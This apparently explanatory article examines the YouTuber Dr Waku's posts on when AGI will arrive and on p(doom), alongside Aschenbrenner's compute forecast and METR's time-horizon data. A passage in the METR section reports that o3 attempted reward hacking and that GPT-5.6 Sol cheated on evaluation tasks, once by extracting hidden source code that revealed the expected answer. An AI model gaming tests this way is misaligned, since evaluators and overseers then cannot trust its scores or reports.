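# Dr Waku on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause catastrophe

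## Who Dr Waku is and where their views are recorded

Dr Waku is the public name of an AI research scientist who makes YouTube videos about artificial intelligence and its risks. Anyone who covers that subject soon faces the questions of when AI will match people across roughly the whole range of intellectual work, a milestone called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how likely AI at or beyond that level is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters give very different answers to both.

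Dr Waku (2025) describes themselves on the social network Bluesky as a "YouTuber, AI research scientist, computer science PhD". They started their YouTube channel in April 2023, and on its second anniversary, 5 April 2025, they reported 28,600 subscribers and 1.25 million views. They had reported 24,000 subscribers the previous November, so the channel was gaining roughly a thousand a month. It may have grown a good deal in the twenty months since that anniversary, but its following then was modest by YouTube's standards. The science channel Primer has nearly two million subscribers, according to Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates.

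Dr Waku is part of the AI safety community as well as a commentator on it. In November 2024 they asked for money to cover the 2025 costs of their channel, which they described as "on AI safety". In March 2025 they pointed people who wanted to make AI safety videos to a grant programme and offered to help. Their profile on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, lists five donations of $10 to $250, mostly to AI safety projects. The donations are evidence of commitment to the cause, but they don't show how likely Dr Waku thinks a catastrophe is.

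### Videos, posts and interviews

Dr Waku's videos should be the main record of their views, since a video is dated and long enough for them to give their reasons in their own words. However, explaining someone else's forecast in a video does not mean they agree with it. It is hard to tell from their posts which videos discuss when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause catastrophe. The posts that open their Bluesky threads between November 2024 and June 2025 name no video on either subject, so they provide no titles or dates to list. It would be surprising if there were no such videos, since the channel is about AI and society and was two years old by then.

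The posts are less detailed, but they are first-hand, and in some of them Dr Waku states a belief outright. On 19 March 2025 they wrote that they believe it is "likely impossible to fully defend an LLM against jailbreaks". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to break its own rules.) This is about the best evidence a short post can give of someone's views, because it makes a definite claim in the first person and the word "likely" gives at least a rough idea of their confidence. On 28 May 2025 they wrote that AI "will change life as we know it", which is just as plainly their own view but gives no date for the change. No opening post from those months gives a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe.

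In other posts, Dr Waku shares news. On 16 May 2025 they announced a forthcoming book by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and described it as a book about the existential risk from superintelligence. Announcing the book does not necessarily mean that they agree with its title.

Reposts are even weaker evidence of Dr Waku's views. In December 2024 Dr Waku reposted someone else's post about an article in the journal *Nature*. The post warned that AGI would bring huge risks whenever it arrived, while the article's subtitle said that large language models were unlikely to reach AGI on their own. A person might share the post because they accept both claims, or only one, or because they found the article interesting.

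Interviews can be the best source, because a host can press for a number that the guest would not have volunteered. Dr Waku has given at least two. *Intro to AI Security with Dr Waku*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for human control of AI, is about jailbreaks and well-funded attackers who get hold of current models. Mindblowers' *Will AI bring us a world of abundance or Cyberpunk?* is broader, and its listing mentions a "coming automation cliff in the late 2020s and early 2030s". That phrase is the listing writer's, not Dr Waku's, and it is a claim about jobs. An automation cliff could come before AGI or some time after it. Neither listing attributes an AGI date to Dr Waku.

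### What a forecast has to contain

The working definition of AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task", and add that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. AI could meet the working definition years before it meets this one, because a single stubborn weakness would rule out "any task" but not "nearly all" intellectual work. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page that tracks progress towards the milestone, sets a lower bar, the average human, but also requires the ability to act in the physical world.

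Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People use this word even more loosely. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* uses it for a machine at the level of a human expert in practically any field, which is close to what many people mean by AGI. Frost and Miotti's *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, the script of an animated video about extinction risk, follows AI until it is "vastly smarter than all of humanity combined". So "superintelligence by 2030" may refer to AI at either level.

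A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other AI milestone will arrive. (Dr Waku has used the word more loosely. In a post of 24 March 2025, they promise "a few timelines about AI" and then give mostly growth rates.) The best way to state a timeline is as a set of probabilities over dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. A headline writer could accurately shorten this single view to "AGI possible by 2030", "AGI in 2045" or "AGI this century". Now suppose a second person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030. A podcast might present either view under the title "AGI by 2030", but if 2030 passes without AGI, only the second person has much to explain. When the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as in the abstract for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational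 Awareness* (2024), he gives a date but no probability.

A forecast needs a clearly defined milestone as well as a date and a probability. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, a reader compared two survey results. The median AI expert in one survey gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, while the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predicting events) in the other gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Some of that 35-year gap must come from asking different people. Some probably comes from asking different questions, since automating every job requires robots, willing customers and permissive laws as well as intelligence. Neither survey took account of the AI models of 2026, so the two dates are a poor guide to current opinion, but forecasts about different milestones are still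 hard to compare.

The same reader complained about Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In 2023 Amodei said that something much like AGI was two or three years off. Twenty months later it still seemed to be two or three years off, which the reader found suspicious. The reader may be right to be suspicious, but Amodei had also said in 2023 that the date "depends on the thresholds", and without knowing the thresholds nobody can tell whether the forecast slipped or the second one was about a more capable machine. When a forecaster leaves the milestone vague, it is hard to prove the forecast wrong, and for the same reason the forecaster can't claim much credit if it seems right.

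### Catastrophe and p(doom)

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. The second kind includes outcomes that people would survive, such as an inescapable dystopia or a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to recover would not count. Dr Waku's usage is a bit different. In a post of 15 March 2025, they sorted AI safety problems by where the malicious goals come from, and reserved "existential risk" for cases in which those goals come from the AI. If a person used AI to engineer a pandemic that killed everyone, it would count under the usual definition, which is based on the outcome, but not obviously under Dr Waku's.

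Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. One person can give different estimates depending on how "doom" is defined. A commenter on *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, another forum discussion, put p(doom) in the single digits if "doom" means that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone, and higher if it means extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

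Dates do the same thing, because a catastrophe has more time to happen by 2100 than by 2040. So do conditions. When Shapira interviewed Justin Helps, who makes the Primer videos, Shapira split the question in two: can AI kill us, and if it can, will it? On the second half Helps was at about 95%. That is not yet a p(doom). If the two halves multiply, as the wording suggests, then

P(doom by a date) = P(AI can kill us by that date) × P(it does, if it can),

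and the 95% fills in only the last term. A person who shared it and gave AI a 10% chance of becoming able to kill everyone by 2040 would have a p(doom) of 9.5% for that date (0.10 × 0.95). Raise the 10% to 80%, and the p(doom) goes up to 76%. Quote the 95% alone and Helps sounds certain of disaster, when the figure has no date on it and applies only if AI becomes capable enough.

In UC San Diego's lecture slides *Existential risk*, the lecturer asks whether a probability like p(doom) is a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency needs repeated trials. A surgeon can say that an operation fails 2% of the time because thousands of patients have had it, but nobody can repeat the arrival of AGI and count how often it causes extinction, so p(doom) can only be a degree of belief. The lecturer notes that most existing estimates come from polling people for their opinions. Axios says there is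 no scientific way to determine the odds, which seems right if it means that nobody can measure them. The numbers are still useful because "5% by 2040" is easier to question, and to check against a person's other beliefs, than "quite worried".

### Whether AGI is already here

Not everyone agrees that AGI has yet to arrive. Dr Waku gave one reason for this disagreement on 16 March 2025: "AI has always had the problem of moving goalposts." Their first example was a pair of search algorithms, Dijkstra's and A*, which find the shortest route through a network and which people soon dismissed as "just search". They also cited machine victories over the best humans at chess, the quiz show Jeopardy and the board game Go, which made the news and then "quickly became the new normal".

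Once people can see how a machine does something, they tend to stop thinking of it as a sign of intelligence, though some of the examples show this better than others. A* came out of AI research, in a project to build a robot that could plan its own movements, but Edsger Dijkstra devised the older algorithm to show off a new computer, and it was never labelled "AI". The games show a milder effect than the algorithms do, because people who stop being amazed by a chess program have got used to it, which is different from deciding that it was never AI.

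A good reply is that every one of these systems was narrow. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not play chess. Somebody who watched those matches and said "impressive, but not general intelligence" was not moving a goalpost, because generality had been the goal all along. Many people had wrongly supposed that only a broadly intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Once a narrow machine did so, chess was no longer much use as a test of general intelligence.

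The reply works well against Deep Blue but much less well against a large language model, since a single model can write software, explain a contract and work through a mathematical proof. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios in 2026 that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has a commercial interest in saying so, but the description is fair. The argument has therefore moved from whether the machines are general to how much is still missing, which again depends on the definition of AGI. In *ASI pill*, a podcast that repackages other people's interviews, Parzival reports that the technologist Alex Wissner-Gross believes AGI arrived in the summer of 2020, presumably with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. This is a second-hand summary, and the date is very early. The claim is wrong by the working definition, which requires a system to do nearly all intellectual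 work as well as people, because GPT-3 could not do that. It is easier to defend if "general" only means that one system can attempt almost anything.

Helps is at the other end of the range. When Shapira asked about AGI by 2040, Helps called the programming tool Claude Code very impressive but "a long way from playing the universe like a video game". A machine that could do that would be far past AGI by the working definition and well into superintelligence. Helps and Wissner-Gross could agree on everything a model can do and still put the arrival of AGI more than twenty years apart.

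## Growth in computing power and Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner measured how fast the resources behind AI were growing, projected that growth forward a few years, and concluded that AGI could well arrive by 2027. He now runs a hedge fund based on the essay's thesis, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*, so he has a financial stake in the forecast. It is unknown what Dr Waku thinks of the essay or whether they accept its date, but in March 2025 they posted growth figures very close to the ones Aschenbrenner starts from.

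By AGI, Aschenbrenner means an AI system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expects that such a system could also do basically every job that people can do remotely, so his definition is close to the working definition. He allows that robotics might take longer, and that laws might slow the use of AI in fields like medicine.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner sets out the main argument in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He counts progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about three.

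He begins with compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The compute used to train the most advanced models had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half, roughly tripling annually. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, amounted to only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. Most of the difference came from companies spending far more money, and some from chips designed for AI.

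Algorithms improve too. If a new training method gets the same performance from a tenth of the compute, adopting it helps a company as much as buying ten times as many chips. Aschenbrenner therefore multiplies the two kinds of growth and calls the result effective compute. Multiplying factors means adding OOMs, so 0.5 OOMs a year from compute and 0.5 from algorithms make 1 OOM a year, or a factor of ten. The best evidence on algorithms comes from image recognition, where efficiency rose by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods.

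Aschenbrenner relates effective compute to ability by comparing two of OpenAI's models. He likens GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler because it could barely write a few plausible sentences in a row. He likens GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler because it could write code and beat most high-school students on their exams. He then estimates what went into that improvement and what the following years would add.

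| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Other gains | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

If 5 OOMs turned a preschooler into a smart high-schooler, he reasons, another 5 should produce something that can outperform people with PhDs.

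The best guess of 5 OOMs is a little odd, since Aschenbrenner describes the period as four years, which at 1 OOM a year gives 4. The trend does give about 5 if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, but then the second jump takes over five years, while the first took about four. The first was faster partly because OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a whole data centre in about a year, which a company can do only once.

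### Unhobbling, and AI that does AI research

Effective compute leaves out a source of progress that Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means removing the handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, early language models had to answer a hard maths problem without working through it first. Letting them write out their reasoning could help as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the combined effect of several such changes on tasks for AI agents. The raw GPT-4 model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and the same model with better training, tools and supporting software scored nearly 40%.

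In 2024 models still had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer the way an office worker does, and could only reason usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes. Aschenbrenner expected companies to fix all of this by 2027 and produce a "drop-in remote worker" that could spend weeks on a project. He thought longer reasoning might be especially valuable. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking time can replace about 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs of extra thinking time would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of training compute, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

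In part II of *Situational Awareness*, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that companies could soon run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, at ten or more times human speed. If these systems fitted a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, they would gain 5 OOMs (ten years at 0.5 OOMs a year), and superintelligence might follow AGI in less than a year. He also describes a slower scenario, in which the last parts of a researcher's job are hard to automate and superintelligence comes by the end of the decade.

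The most serious difficulty is that AI research needs experiments, and 100 million researchers would all be waiting for the same chips. Aschenbrenner replies that they would only have to use the chips ten times as efficiently as people do, by catching bugs early and choosing better experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that such care could reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. This evidence is informal, and ten is the top of the range, though he expects further savings from better intuition about what will work.

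His friend James Bradbury made the good counterargument that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. Perhaps extra researchers are not much use without extra chips. But automated researchers inside a company would know its secrets, which academics don't. Forethought, a research organisation, later studied the same question and agreed that automated researchers would soon outnumber today's human ones by orders of magnitude. It is harder to say how much they could achieve on existing hardware. The answer affects how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI, but not whether AGI arrives by 2027.

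### Dr Waku's growth figures

On 24 March 2025, Dr Waku posted that algorithmic gains double every 8 months and that the amount of compute used grows tenfold every two years. They did not add the figures up or convert them to Aschenbrenner's units, but the arithmetic is short:

- Algorithms: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold a year, or 0.45 OOMs
- Compute: 10^(1/2) ≈ 3.2-fold a year, or 0.5 OOMs
- Effective compute: 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 OOMs a year, or about ninefold

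Aschenbrenner puts growth in effective compute at one order of magnitude a year, or tenfold. Over four years, Dr Waku's rates multiply effective compute by about 6,400 and Aschenbrenner's by 10,000. The difference amounts to less than three months of growth at these rates. The rough agreement does not strongly confirm either set of figures, since both probably come from the same few estimates.

A person can accept these growth rates and still reject 2027, because the rates only describe what goes into AI. Forecasting a date also requires a view on how much unhobbling will help and a rule for turning effective compute into ability. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs between 0 and 6 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4 had, with every amount equally likely. If the world adds 5 OOMs by the end of 2027, they should give AGI an 83% chance of arriving by then (5 ÷ 6). Someone who thinks the range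 is 0 to 20 OOMs should say 25%. Dr Waku's post contains no such rule, but it does include a growth rate for the length of tasks that AI agents can do, which is a more direct measure of ability.

Some critics think the whole approach fails because "OOMs" are a loose unit that sounds scientific. This is unfair as a criticism of the compute figures, since anyone with the data can count calculations. It is also a bit unfair as a criticism of the algorithmic figures, which are hard to measure but have a clear meaning (how much less compute a new method needs for the same result). The criticism is much stronger against unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner admits is hard to put on the same scale, and against the comparison with schoolchildren, because GPT-4 knew far more than any high-schooler but failed at things a child can do. He calls the comparison "highly imperfect", but his forecast depends on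 it, because he gives no other reason to think that 5 more OOMs are enough for AGI, rather than 3 or 15.

### Whether the growth can continue

When Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, AI companies were already close to running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public archive of the web held about 30 trillion without duplicates. Training on the same text again helps at first, but adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall for this reason, but he expected companies to get around the shortage by having models practise as well as read, much as AlphaGo first imitated expert players and then improved by playing millions of games against itself.

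He seems to have been right. Within months of the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a detailed review of the essay's predictions, Dubach (2026) notes that much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. This means the data shortage no longer undermines the forecast, but it also makes effective compute a less reliable guide to progress, because some of the biggest gains came from changing what companies use compute for.

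Electricity is a harder limit. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calculates that the largest training cluster of about 2030 would need 100 gigawatts (GW). That is more than 20% of US electricity production, which had grown by barely 5% in a decade. He argues that the United States has plenty of natural gas to meet this demand. By his estimate, about 1,200 new wells could supply the cluster, and 40 drilling rigs could finish them in under a year.

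It may well be feasible to drill the wells, but generating power from the gas also requires turbines. Aschenbrenner thought the power plants would take about two years to build, but Dubach reports that waiting times for large turbines have since reached six years. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of what drives decisions about data centres, concludes that "time to power is what matters most", ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. So Aschenbrenner was right that power is the bottleneck, but too optimistic about how easily money and determination would remove it.

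Others object that a trend can stop, so extending it on a chart proves nothing. Aschenbrenner answers that people who trusted the trends have made better predictions than people who didn't. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of questions from high-school competitions, and professional forecasters expected modest gains. A year later the best score was 50%. This is a fair point about the skeptics, but it doesn't show that the trends will continue until AGI.

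Aschenbrenner expects this growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s, because nobody will be able to afford a cluster costing much more than a trillion dollars and the easy improvements to chips and algorithms will have been made. He concludes that AGI will probably either come within about a decade or take much longer. If he is right and AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it would be a mistake to assume that it must be close.

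### The forecast in late 2026

The essay's forecasts for computing hardware have held up well so far. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster in about 2026 to have the power of a million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and to draw about 1 GW. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest single site at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026. That growth of about 0.6 OOMs a year is slightly faster than his trend, though it measures a site's capacity rather than the computing power any company used to train a model. The largest site by electricity use drew 946 MW in June 2026, and Epoch AI expected another to pass 1 GW in October.

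His next forecast, a 10 GW cluster in about 2028, looks much less likely, because Epoch AI projects that the largest site will have under 1.7 GW at the start of that year. With chips as efficient as those at the leading site in March 2026, 1.7 GW would run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.1 OOMs above the cluster that trained GPT-4, but his best guess for 2027 requires nearly 3. Newer chips are more efficient, and a company can spread training over several sites, so the real shortfall should be smaller. Money is not the obstacle, since Carnegie Endowment cites an April 2026 news report that forecasts over $1 trillion of capital spending by big technology companies in 2027, in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate for AI investment.

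Current growth estimates are also close to his. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, which collects other people's figures, reports that training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency is still doubling every 8 months. Together, these amount to 1.05 to 1.15 OOMs a year. The algorithmic estimate is less certain, since outsiders still have to guess at what the leading companies have discovered.

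Aschenbrenner predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. At the time, the best model scored about 60% and experts in the relevant field scored about 80%. By May 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Dubach, who finds that most of the technical predictions have come true or are on course. The political predictions have done badly. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028, but there was little sign of this happening.

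The prediction that matters most for AGI is the drop-in remote worker. In autumn 2025, AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* still described chatbots' inability to reliably do tasks on a computer on their own as a big gap. AI agents have improved enormously since then and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research at AI companies, but not all of it. AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense has therefore not arrived, though his forecast has a year left to run.

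## How long a task AI can finish, and what that says about dates

It is unclear when Dr Waku expects AGI to arrive, or whether their view has changed since 2023. The closest thing to a date is the Mindblowers listing's prediction of an "automation cliff" for jobs in the late 2020s and early 2030s. The listing leaves open whether AI is "on the path to godlike intelligence", so it does not predict AGI by then.

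Dr Waku has, however, given a growth rate that other people use to forecast dates. In the 24 March 2025 post on compute and algorithms, Dr Waku also wrote that the length of tasks AI agents can perform is doubling every 7 months. This figure comes from METR, which had just published it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve is roughly

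P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance.

In METR's first set of results, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about 10.5 times in six years, an average of just under seven months per doubling.

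If the trend continues, AI agents would go from a one-hour horizon in early 2025 to a 40-hour horizon, a normal working week, in spring 2028. That takes 5.3 doublings (2^5.3 ≈ 40) at 7 months each, or about 37 months.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, so a one-week horizon by 2028 would not mean that AI could do a week of anyone's job. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. The people who set the times had no prior knowledge of the project, so a 40-hour task is closer to a new contractor's week than to an experienced employee's. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

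Exponential growth makes that problem less serious for forecasting than it sounds. If the horizon for some kind of office work is 100 times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is just under four years at Dr Waku's rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so the delay may be about that long. A change in the trend itself is a bigger risk to the forecast.

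### Faster growth and a worn-out test

So far the doubling time has shortened, which points to earlier dates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary that draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows about 7-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of about 17 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the best model at that point would have had a horizon of just over three hours.

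The 17-hour estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI described the same difficulty with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even so, the bottom of the Mythos interval is more than twice what the old trend predicted, so the speed-up is hard to attribute to noise alone.

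Cheating has made the newest models harder still to measure. In April 2025 Dr Waku quoted METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 had attempted "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Fourteen months later, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

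Counting cheats as failures makes sense for judging what work AI can be trusted with. It may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the problem legitimately. Either way, nobody can now tell from METR's data whether the trend continued through the second half of 2026.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, shows how someone might use such a trend to forecast AGI. It puts recent growth at tenfold a year, a bit above METR's current fit, and gives a median of three years to AGI, or around 2029. The author nevertheless expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

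Predicting when AGI will arrive from this trend requires choosing the horizon that would count as AGI. If the horizon starts at 17 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 129 days, it reaches a working month, or about 167 hours, in mid-2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. Making the threshold twelve times longer therefore delays the date by only 15 months. People who expect AGI much later than this must think that the growth will slow down, or that a long horizon on tidy software tasks isn't close to AGI.

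### Half-lives and reliable work

A 50% success rate is not good enough for most jobs. On 27 June 2025, Dr Waku wrote that AI agents have a half-life, "the same type of half-life as in nuclear chemistry". The idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had analysed METR's data that spring. Dr Waku's opening post does not name Ord.

A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has already lasted. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. If it gets through a one-hour task half the time, it gets through a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a three-hour task an eighth of the time. In general,

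P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is again the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. To find the longest task that an agent can do at some success rate S, rearrange this to t = h × log₂(1/S).

| Success rate | Horizon, if the 50% horizon is 60 minutes | Delay behind the 50% horizon at 7-month doubling | Delay at 129-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | none | none |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 11 months | 7 months |
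| 99% | 52 seconds | 43 months | 26 months |

Under the half-life model, a company that wants a 40-hour task done correctly 99 times out of 100 has to wait until the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the task. From a one-hour horizon in early 2025, that takes 11.4 doublings, compared with 5.3 for a 50% success rate. At Dr Waku's rate of one doubling every 7 months, the date moves from spring 2028 to late 2031. Dr Waku's opening post draws no conclusion about AGI, but anyone who accepts both that rate and the half-life model should expect a gap of several years between AI that can often do a job and AI that can do it reliably without supervision.

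There is good evidence that the model is too simple and that success depends much more on the task than on luck. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came at random, like radioactive decay, six attempts at one of these tasks would all end the same way no more than about 7% of the time. In fact, this happened with about two-thirds of the tasks.

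This helps with reliability if a company can learn which tasks an agent always gets right, because it can then rely on the agent for those, even when they take a person hours. But trying again is less useful than the half-life suggests. Seven independent attempts at a task with even odds would produce at least one success 99% of the time, which is excellent if someone can check the answers easily, but retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails.

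The half-life model also overestimates the 80% horizon. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but in the figures Metavert lists for recent AI models, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours under the half-life model, but METR estimated 70 minutes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, because an agent that fails certain short tasks every time can't reach 80% until the tasks are very short. If horizons double every 7 months, a four-to-tenfold gap means that 80% reliability on tasks of a given length arrives 14 to 23 months after 50% reliability, compared with the 11 months the half-life model predicts.

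These 80% figures are uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, and METR's data now puts it at 49. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%. The 52 seconds in the table is therefore an extrapolation. It also assumes that any mistake makes the agent fail the task, and an agent that tests its work and fixes its mistakes could do far better.

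### AI that does AI research

AI research is the work that matters most for predicting when AGI will arrive, since AI that could do it might speed up everything else. In November 2024 Dr Waku reposted a summary of METR's comparison between AI agents and human experts on machine learning engineering. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the people scored twice as high when both had 32. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so the comparison did not quite test what one person can do in a long stretch. Still, the people gained more from extra time than the agents did. The result is now out of date because it covers the models of late 2024, whose time horizons were well under an hour.

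On 2 April 2025 Dr Waku posted about PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce 20 recent AI papers from scratch, which includes understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The best agent at its launch scored about 21%. "In other words, AI must become an (AI) research scientist," Dr Waku wrote. That overstates it a little, because someone who reproduces a paper already knows that the idea is worth trying and roughly what the answer should be, while a research scientist spends much of the time finding that out. PaperBench is a good test of whether AI can carry out research that a person has planned.

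In their post of 28 May 2025, Dr Waku called AI "another, faster feedback loop of reasoning and intelligence beyond the human brain". As worded, this means that thinking now also happens outside brains, and faster. That claim is broader and weaker than Aschenbrenner's argument that AI will build better AI, which will build better AI again. A person could believe it without expecting AI to improve itself.

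OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) later estimated that the company's agents finished without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 25% for code that serves models to 79% for watching over training runs.

These numbers are low compared with METR's. Models with horizons of about 16 hours on METR's tidy tasks should score much higher than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The gap is about what we would expect from messier work, and it suggests that the horizon for real research is closer to three hours than to two days. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

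If every task took three hours, the half-life model would convert the rise from 23% to 46% into a rise in horizon from 1.4 to 2.7 hours, nearly a doubling in seven months. That is close to the rate Dr Waku cited, but under METR's flatter curve the same percentages would mean the horizon grew almost threefold or more. Two data points can't settle which is right, but they do show that AI's share of real research is growing quickly and was still well short of 100% in October 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had put all three GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR likewise did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research.

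### What lab leaders and forecasters expect

The heads of the leading AI companies became more confident around the time of Dr Waku's posts. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but that statement gave no date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful capabilities within two to three years, so by January 2028 at the latest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken of ten years the previous autumn, but now said "probably three to five years", or 2028 to 2030. Neither deadline has passed.

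Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow AI development, and Altman and Hassabis backed the call, as Axios reported that December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. A delay that short only makes sense if the next model is expected within months. In September, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target and not a forecast.

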